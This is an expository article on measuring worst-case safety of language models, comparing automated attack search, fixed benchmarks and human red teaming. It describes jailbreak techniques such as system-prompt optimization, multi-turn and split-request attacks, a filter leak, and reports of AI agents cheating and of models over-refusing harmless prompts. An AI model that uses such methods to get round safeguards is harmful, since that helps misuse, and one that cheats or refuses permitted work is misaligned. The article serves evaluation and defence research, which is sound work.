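# Adversarial optimization as a test of worst-case AI model safety

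## What a worst-case safety evaluation tries to measure

Adversarial optimization, or automated attack search, uses an algorithm to search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail. With a language model, the algorithm repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a harmful output. This is one of three ways to look for a model's worst behaviour. The other two are fixed benchmarks, which are sets of prewritten test prompts that evaluators run unchanged on every model, and human red teaming, in which people try by hand to make the model misbehave. Evaluators disagree about how far to trust each method, partly because worst-case behaviour is hard to measure.

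### Average and worst case

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one input in a million and harmless answers to all the others. A casual user who types twenty questions a day sends about 7,300 a year and has less than a 1% chance of hitting the bad input, so the model is safe for this user. Now suppose someone wants the harmful answer and can search for the input that produces it. Once they find it, they can get the harmful answer from the same model every time, and so can anyone they share the input with.

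The casual user's risk is an average and the attacker's is a maximum. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the contrast precise as expected risk and worst-case risk. For a language model the two look like this:

Average risk = the mean, over inputs x from ordinary use, of P(harmful output | x)

Worst-case risk = the maximum, over inputs x in X(B), of P(harmful output | x)

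P(harmful output | x) is the probability that the model gives a harmful output on input x. B is the attacker's budget of queries, computation, money, time and skill, and X(B) is the set of inputs it allows. Worst-case behaviour is the most harmful behaviour that any input in X(B) can produce. In the example, the average risk is one in a million, but the worst-case risk is 1 if X(B) contains the bad input.

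The formula includes a probability because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The attacker's budget therefore includes the number of attempts. A prompt that works one time in a thousand looks harmless in a single test, but someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

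An evaluator can estimate a system's average failure rate by testing it on random inputs and counting the failures. According to the guidelines for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a few hundred or a few thousand inputs are often enough. This method does not work for measuring the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure, so the system looks just like one that never fails. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to search for failures deliberately.

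### Attackers and accidents

People measure a model's worst-case behavior for two reasons. An adversary may search for an input that makes the model behave unsafely, or such an input may turn up in ordinary use. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose makers care how it behaves in the worst conditions even if nobody wants it to crash.

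Accidents become more likely as a model answers more queries. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, Angell and colleagues expect one harmful output a day on average (the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%). At billions of queries a day, the same rate means thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They measured the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, and defined "worst-query risk" as the largest of these probabilities among n queries. This risk grew predictably with n. Their forecasts of misuse at 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

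Worst-query risk is also a maximum, but only over the queries that happen to arrive, whereas an attacker can write anything. An automated search may find a string of gibberish that makes the model fail but that no ordinary user would type. That finding is serious for someone worried about attackers and close to irrelevant for someone worried about accidents. A failed attack is better evidence about accidents. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues count a powerful adversary's inability to make a system fail as strong evidence that chance will not do it either, though this depends heavily on how powerful the adversary is.

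### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Say a search tries ten thousand prompts, and the best of them produces a harmful output 30% of the time. The worst-case risk is then at least 30%, because a maximum cannot be smaller than any of the values it ranges over. It might be 100%, since a prompt that the search never tried might work every time. And if the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, which everyone knew before the test began. So a search can show that a model is weak, and cannot prove that it is strong. (Even the 30% assumes that the outputs really were harmful and that the evaluator drew enough of them to trust the figure.)

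An attack that misses the worst input always makes the model look safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues describe this as a downward bias in the measured risk. By contrast, a random sample can put an average too high or too low, and these errors cancel over many samples. Papers that report robustness instead of risk make the same claim when they call an attack's result an upper bound on robustness.

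Certification means proving that no allowed input does worse than some figure, which gives an upper bound on the worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the true value as lying between the worst result found by attacks and the bound proved by certification. Computing that value exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows. Certification has worked mainly for small models under narrow threat models, and even there it often leaves a wide gap between the two bounds. For a large language model, evaluators are in practice left with the lower bound, which is the worst result their attacks have found.

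In 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured how often attacks miss failures that exist, using test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a word it would otherwise produce about once in a million times. Then they ran two leading attack algorithms of the day on the same problems. The better one solved 11.1% of them and the other 3.1%. Even with ten times as much text to alter, the better one solved only 30.6%. Every case had a solution, so each miss was a failure of the attack and not evidence that the model was safe. Attack algorithms have improved since, but this check is still useful. Anyone who cites a failed attack in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, should be able to show how often the same attack finds failures that are known to exist.

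### The terms of an attack

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless the attacks are specified. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. What the attacker knows depends mostly on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see what the model returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers into those who also see the model's scores for each possible next word and those who see only the finished text. An attacker without the weights can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public, then try it on the target model. If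 the attack works there too, it is said to transfer.

A defender's safeguards are refusal training, filters, account bans and anything else that stops a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak does this for most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the model will read, to turn the model against the user's wishes. Prompt injection is often easier to score. An evaluator can simply check whether an unauthorized email was sent, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, but someone has to read a jailbroken answer and decide whether it is harmful.

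That someone is the judge, which may be a person or, very often, another language model. The judge's verdicts produce the attack success rate, or ASR. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of red teaming, give the usual formula:

ASR = number of adversarial queries with which the model complies ÷ number of queries in the test set

Studies differ in how they decide that a model has complied. Some check for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and others have a language model judge the response. The attack success rate (ASR) can also be a share of attempts or a share of target behaviours. Llama's 1.6% and 74.0% are both shares of the same 313 requests, and they differ mainly because of the number of tries at each request. An ASR is also not the same as worst-case risk, because it is an average. A search that succeeds on 2% of 300 requests has a low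 ASR but has still broken the model on six of them.

### What image classifiers taught

Researchers had already faced many of the same problems with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In 2013 they found that a change too small for a person to see could make a classifier mistake one object for another. The task was clearly defined, since the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and a wrong label counted as success.

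Defensive distillation, an early defence, retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. It had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built three stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, showing that the defence had stopped the earlier attacks without fixing the underlying weaknesses.

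In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the attack part of the training goal. An inner step looks for the allowed change to the input that most increases the model's error, and an outer step trains the model to keep that error small. For the inner step they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the error and moves them back within the allowed range whenever they leave it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. They warned that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

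That 46% held up better than most of the larger claims around it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, including the method of Mądry's group. Seven seemed strong because they obfuscated their gradients, meaning that they scrambled or removed the signal an attack follows, for example with a random step. The inputs that could fool the models still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, but the attacks did not overturn the claims of Mądry's group. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues used attacks that need no gradients to cut one image-cleaning defence's accuracy from 75% to zero.

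The field learned to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call evaluation without them "of very limited utility". But adaptive attacks depend on the skill and honesty of whoever runs them, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. It lowered the accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%, and a version that needs slightly more computation gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for every model but one. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim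 that it was the strongest possible attack.

Work on language models then followed this discipline less closely. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in tests with old prompts or generic attacks. When they adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

### Why text is harder

Searching for an attack is harder in text than in images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word can only be replaced with another word. A gradient therefore tends to point to a place between words where no text exists, and the search has to jump from one piece of text to the next. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna, an open chat model, through its text input, and the best algorithm produced the targeted toxic output 8% of the time. They also attacked Mini GPT-4, which feeds images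 into Vicuna, by making small continuous changes to the image, and this attack worked every time. Since the underlying language model was the same, most of its apparent robustness to text attacks was probably due to the difficulty of searching through text.

Text also lacks a natural limit on the attacker. With images, the cap on pixel changes gave everyone the same problem and a way to catch a broken test. Without the cap, any attack should succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not carry over to text. Automated attacks on language models can already use any text, and they still often failed on models that people could break by hand.

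Harm also has no precise definition. A test can check a label against the correct one, but whether an answer is harmful depends on its detail, its accuracy and who is asking. An optimization algorithm requires a goal written as a formula, so searches use a proxy for harm, such as the probability that the reply opens with a phrase of agreement. Benchmarks add to the confusion when they include matters of policy. Schwinn and colleagues observe that some count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

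Rando and colleagues are not persuaded that keeping a chatbot from revealing certain information, whatever the prompt, is easier than making a classifier label every image correctly, because the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and a judge that grades each answer separately may pass them all.

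## The case for fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark sets the prompts, the judge and the scoring rule before any model is tested. Supporters can accept that the benchmark may miss the worst input, because they care more that others can check a safety claim, repeat the test and compare the result with another model's.

For a long time, evaluators could rarely compare safety results across models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models. Developers reported results on narrow sets of tests they chose themselves, and the UK AI Safety Institute published scores for five models without naming them. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

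### How HarmBench works

Before HarmBench, papers on automated attacks used at least nine different test set-ups, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024). With the simple text-matching judges of the time, changing only the length of the model's answer could shift an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench has 510 target behaviours, all things that most reasonable people would not want a public model to do. It draws on the usage policies of four AI companies and leaves out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Of the behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background text and 110 come with an image. In a small check, one author searched Google for answers to samples of 20 requests. The author found answers to about half of the requests sampled from two older test sets, and to none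 of the sampled HarmBench requests with background text.

An attack method then turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The simplest method sends the plain request, and others add jailbreaks written by people or search for effective prompts automatically. The model answers each prompt, choosing the most likely word at each step and stopping at a set length. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and ASR here is the share of a behaviour's prompts on which it did.

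For most behaviours, the judge was a copy of Meta's Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues had trained for the job. They counted a clear attempt as a success even when the result was useless, such as malware that does not run, because they wanted to measure the model's safeguards rather than its skill. They also set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences, and forbade tuning on the other 410.

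HarmBench keeps its behaviours, settings and judge fixed, but several of its attack methods write new prompts for each model. Testing 18 methods and 33 models in the same set-up let Mazeika and colleagues see that every attack did badly on at least one model and that every model was weak against at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones.

### What fixed tests do well

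Prewritten prompts take little compute to run, because the model only has to answer them. One leading search method of the time needed 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to write a single test case for a small model, so writing one for each of a hundred behaviours would take about 33 hours.

Fixed benchmarks also make it easier to see when a model's safeguards change. The biosecurity group SecureBio has a benchmark called BioTIER, with 542 biology prompts written by subject experts. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts when they come from ordinary users and answer the harmless ones. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74% between runs. A filter outside the model accounted for almost all the later refusals, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one after release.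 The share that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. If SecureBio had used a new team or a new search for attacks each time, it would have struggled to tell a change in the safeguards from a change in the attack.

BioTIER's harmless prompts show whether a model refuses too much, which a search for harmful outputs can't detect because a model that refuses everything would pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines both measures in a single index. The index uses five tests and averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Its first version leaves out the more sophisticated attacks and subjects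 on which people disagree about the right response, such as bias.

Buyers and auditors care most that every model gets the same test and that the results can be traced. The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 text models with and without one standard suite of jailbreaks and had the same judge score both rounds. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade. Because the suite is fixed, these results don't depend on whether a skilled attacker was available. MLCommons keeps the datasets, settings, run logs and judge versions, so an auditor who doubts a grade can trace it. The judge may still make mistakes, but everyone can look for them in the same records.

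### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. Two of the benchmarks, which Gray Swan has run on 54 models, use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, compared with 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It is easy to read too much into the smaller differences between models.

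Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the tracker's test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Intervals that wide could hide or reverse the order of two models with similar cheating rates.

A per-attempt score is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

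Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets its attacks from public competitions, 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. People find the attacks, and the benchmark reuses them on later models. Gray Swan has a commercial interest here because it sells private testing to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

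### Leaked items and patched attacks

The main objection to fixed benchmarks is that developers know the test in advance. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents this problem for tests of general ability. It covers 20 public benchmarks and four open base models (models not yet trained as chat assistants). Each model answered a test question and was free to keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers, although they were not in its prompt. It did so for 96% of the items in HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut ERNIE's average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last.

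Deleting the exact test items from the training data would not fully solve contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples can remain and still lead a model to the right answer.

Safety benchmarks also become much less informative when developers train models to refuse published jailbreaks, because a low score may then mean only that the old attacks no longer work. Yet a responsible developer ought to train against known jailbreaks, which makes the model a little safer, whereas training on the questions of a maths test is cheating. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one search method, that method succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but the training helped less against attacks that worked differently. Nasr and colleagues later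 found the same pattern on a larger scale when they re-tested twelve published defences.

It is hard to tell how much this inflates safety scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are separate filters that sort requests into safe and harmful, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training. But many of the new prompts posed as business or research requests, so they may have been harder. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, which makes difficulty alone a poor explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop. However, Granite-Guardian also did worse on the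 public prompts, so its score had less room to fall.

### Private items, renewal and a minimum bar

Keeping the items private, as Gray Swan does, directly addresses the leak, but it gives up some of the openness that made fixed tests attractive, since outsiders have to trust prompts they cannot read. The secrecy is also imperfect, because an evaluator has to send the prompts to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there.

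Replacing a benchmark's prompts deals with patched attacks, and regular competitions supply new ones. However, the new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so old and new scores are no longer comparable. To connect the two sets of scores, an evaluator can keep some old prompts in the new set, or run older models on the new prompts if those models are still available. A test can also keep conditions equal while the attacks vary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, takes this approach and ranks models by what it would cost to break them.

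The most convincing reply, which also concedes the most, is that a fixed benchmark sets a minimum bar. A model that fails on old, public attacks is unsafe against people with no skill, and some models do fail. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, shared on social media, that worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because V4-Pro's weights are public, DeepSeek cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

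A minimum bar can also catch mistakes before release. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026, some with the outside filters switched off so that only the model's own refusals were left. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one such version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models had. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test. However, OpenAI may have restored the model's refusals in general, or mainly on requests like the ones SecureBio had flagged, and running the same test again would give a perfect score in both cases.

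### What happens when a search starts from the benchmark

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, measured how much a fixed set of prompts can miss. They took 150 harmful questions, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, both public benchmarks. They kept the questions fixed and had an algorithm rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. They tried three algorithms, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, all general-purpose tools that developers use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. None needs access to the model's weights.

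OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted as judge and gave each answer a danger score from 0, for a clear refusal, to 1, for detailed and usable help with the harm. The algorithm saw the score, proposed a new system prompt and tried again. It was looking for

s* = the system prompt s that maximizes the mean of J(x, M(s, x)) over the questions x

where M(s, x) is the model's answer to question x under system prompt s, and J is the judge's score. Shamsi and colleagues measured these mean danger scores:

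| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

The worst news for fixed benchmarks is in the order of the models. With the starting prompt, Alibaba's small open model Qwen 3 8B looked almost as safe as Claude and much safer than Gemini. After the SIMBA search it had the highest danger score of the four. Someone who had picked a model by its score on the fixed test would have been badly misled about an attacker willing to run an off-the-shelf tool. (Shamsi and colleagues write that GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every model, but their own figures show the reverse for Qwen and Llama.)

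The direction of the change in danger scores is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. A score of 0.79 is an average grade and does not mean that 79% of the answers were harmful. The same judge, GPT-5.1, both rewarded the algorithms and produced the final scores, so some of the rise may come from prompts that happened to score well with that judge. Mazeika and colleagues had warned against this practice in 2024. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers themselves and agreed with the judge's scores, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

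The result is worrying for small open models because anyone who runs one controls its system prompt and can search for as long as they like. Still, it comes from one small model, and Llama 4 Maverick, which is also open, is far larger.

The study is much less conclusive about the strongest models. Claude's score rose more than sevenfold but still ended at less than half of Qwen's. Gemini's was high from the start, so the fixed questions had already exposed the problem. The starting prompt may have contributed to that score, since it told every model to answer the question. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. A user of an ordinary chat app cannot rewrite the system prompt, and newer systems may have outside filters like the one SecureBio detected on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody can tell from these four rows how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon would hold up against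 the same search.

### Questions a fixed benchmark can answer

Evaluators can use a fixed benchmark to check whether a known attack still works, whether an update weakened a safeguard and how many harmless requests a model refuses. They can also compare how well models resist attackers who copy old prompts and never adapt them, as many real misusers do. A bad score is strong evidence, provided the judge was right, because the failures have already happened and anyone with the prompts can try to reproduce them. A good score does not establish an upper limit on what a determined attacker could get from the model, and Qwen's rise from 0.09 to 0.79 shows how far off such a score can be.

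## The case for human red teams

A fixed benchmark contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, so supporters of human red teaming want people to look for new ones. A skilled tester can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something that no test set or algorithm includes. People can also build up a request over a long conversation, and an expert can tell whether the final answer would help anyone do harm.

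Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had professional testers attack four defences and then asked them about the experience. One tester had relied on a single trick against one defence, found that it hardly ever worked against the next, and devised a new trick that did. Testers also noticed that one defence produced gibberish whenever certain words appeared, even in answers to innocent questions about medicine, a fault that an attack success rate would not have revealed. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message.

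The claim about judging harm is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for the same tools. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, grades conversations. Graders score the user's request before they read the model's reply. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so they still count a tool that an attacker collected in three harmless-looking pieces.

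### Who does the attacking

Some developers and governments have their own red-teaming specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a team that works with most of the leading developers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the team's routine as finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. Such a team can work on one system for hours or days, so it can measure how long an attack takes to find.

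Contractors usually work through a list of target behaviours under a time limit and written scoring rules. The resulting success rate is meaningful only if the graders agree. Oathout and colleagues warn that without a scoring standard, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether there is a problem.

A bounty pays for a specified result. It tests whether anyone invited can get that result and thinks the prize is worth the work. If the prize is small, an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that none of them can.

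Almost anyone can enter an open competition, and the results show which models fail when many people attack them. In October 2026 Gray Swan offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents, with new scenarios every week (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The company also runs private contests, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails. Competitions can find talented people no employer would have looked for, such as the lawyer from Melbourne who performed best in Gray Swan's original arena.

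### The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used both a bounty and an open competition to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

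In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they defined as those that get detailed answers to the vast majority of queries. They argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not check whether the help was correct. They ran a bounty program in which they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could win up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions they got answered.

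Over two months, 183 people took an active part. Nobody got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. At a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six answered. The often-quoted "3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which made it easier to defend.

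Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the software surrounding the filter. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault. The testers found it because they were attacking the whole system, as a real attacker would.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. He has a point, at least about attackers with some training, because a chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer.

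The open competition was a public demo from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on both tests, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case that involved feeding the model parts of the last answer and reworking the prompt for some other questions. Anthropic ruled that the other two methods were not universal, and paid the four participants $55,000 in all.

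If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody finished. Early attempts may also have failed partly because Anthropic didn't announce the prize money until the third day.

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. (The grader was a copy of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions.) Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could have patched them and investigated suspicious users. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than a week and no reason to report a successful jailbreak.

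Anthropic later developed a version of the classifiers that needs much less compute. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. This result is encouraging, but people spent more than twice as long on the public demo, so it does not show that the new filters are stronger. Davies reports that the institute's team also found a number of attacks while working with Anthropic on the classifiers, and helped fix the flaws they exploited.

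### Expert hours as a measure

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The time each jailbreak took still distinguishes these systems, although a count of broken systems would not. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. An already public attack worked on the first, but the second required a new one, so some of the 40-fold increase may come from blocking a known attack.

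Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison covers two systems and one team, and how soon an expert finds a working idea is partly luck. The team also keeps improving, so a system that takes seven hours to break today may be better protected than one that took seven hours a year ago. The figure also doesn't apply to novices, who the institute expects would need far longer.

The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on the subject. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

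The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attacks devised by people. In data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, differences in models' scores on GPQA, a test of general capability, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to targeted work by developers, such as separate filters and extra training. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

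The 2026 figures are mixed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six hours aren't comparable to the earlier seven, which concerned biology rather than hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break.

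### Two studies with opposite results

Li and colleagues found that people did far better than automated attacks. They tested four defences built on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 target behaviours from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each behaviour for at most 30 minutes each, and both a human reviewer and a language model had to confirm a success. They also ran six attack algorithms and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them succeeded. The table gives the percentage of behaviours broken.

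| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 |

(CYGNET is a closed product, so its zero comes from its developers' own tests, which used a different set of attacks and perhaps a different set-up.)

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a 30-challenge practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. People solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used scripts for at least part of the work, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

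The tasks account for much of the difference. On Crucible, the attacker typically has to make a model reveal a hidden string of characters, called a flag. A script can keep trying until it detects the flag, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. On HarmBench, someone has to read an answer to judge whether the attack succeeded, and people usually needed several messages to succeed. The algorithms in Li and colleagues' test could send only one message per attack. They also ran at their default settings, without being tuned to the defences, while the human testers adapted as they went.

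"Automated" also meant something different on Crucible, where a person thought of the attack and wrote the script. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved scripts, the person also worked by hand. Mulla and colleagues recommend this mixture, with people supplying the ideas and scripts running the variations. Their figures give it little support, since mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time and scripts alone 76.9%. But some people may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would lower the success rate of mixed approaches.

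The bigger problem is how they sorted the sessions. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models on less obvious cases. Someone who lost interest after five tries therefore counts as a manual failure. People who write a script are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Some of the 22-point advantage must come from these differences, and the data cannot show how much.

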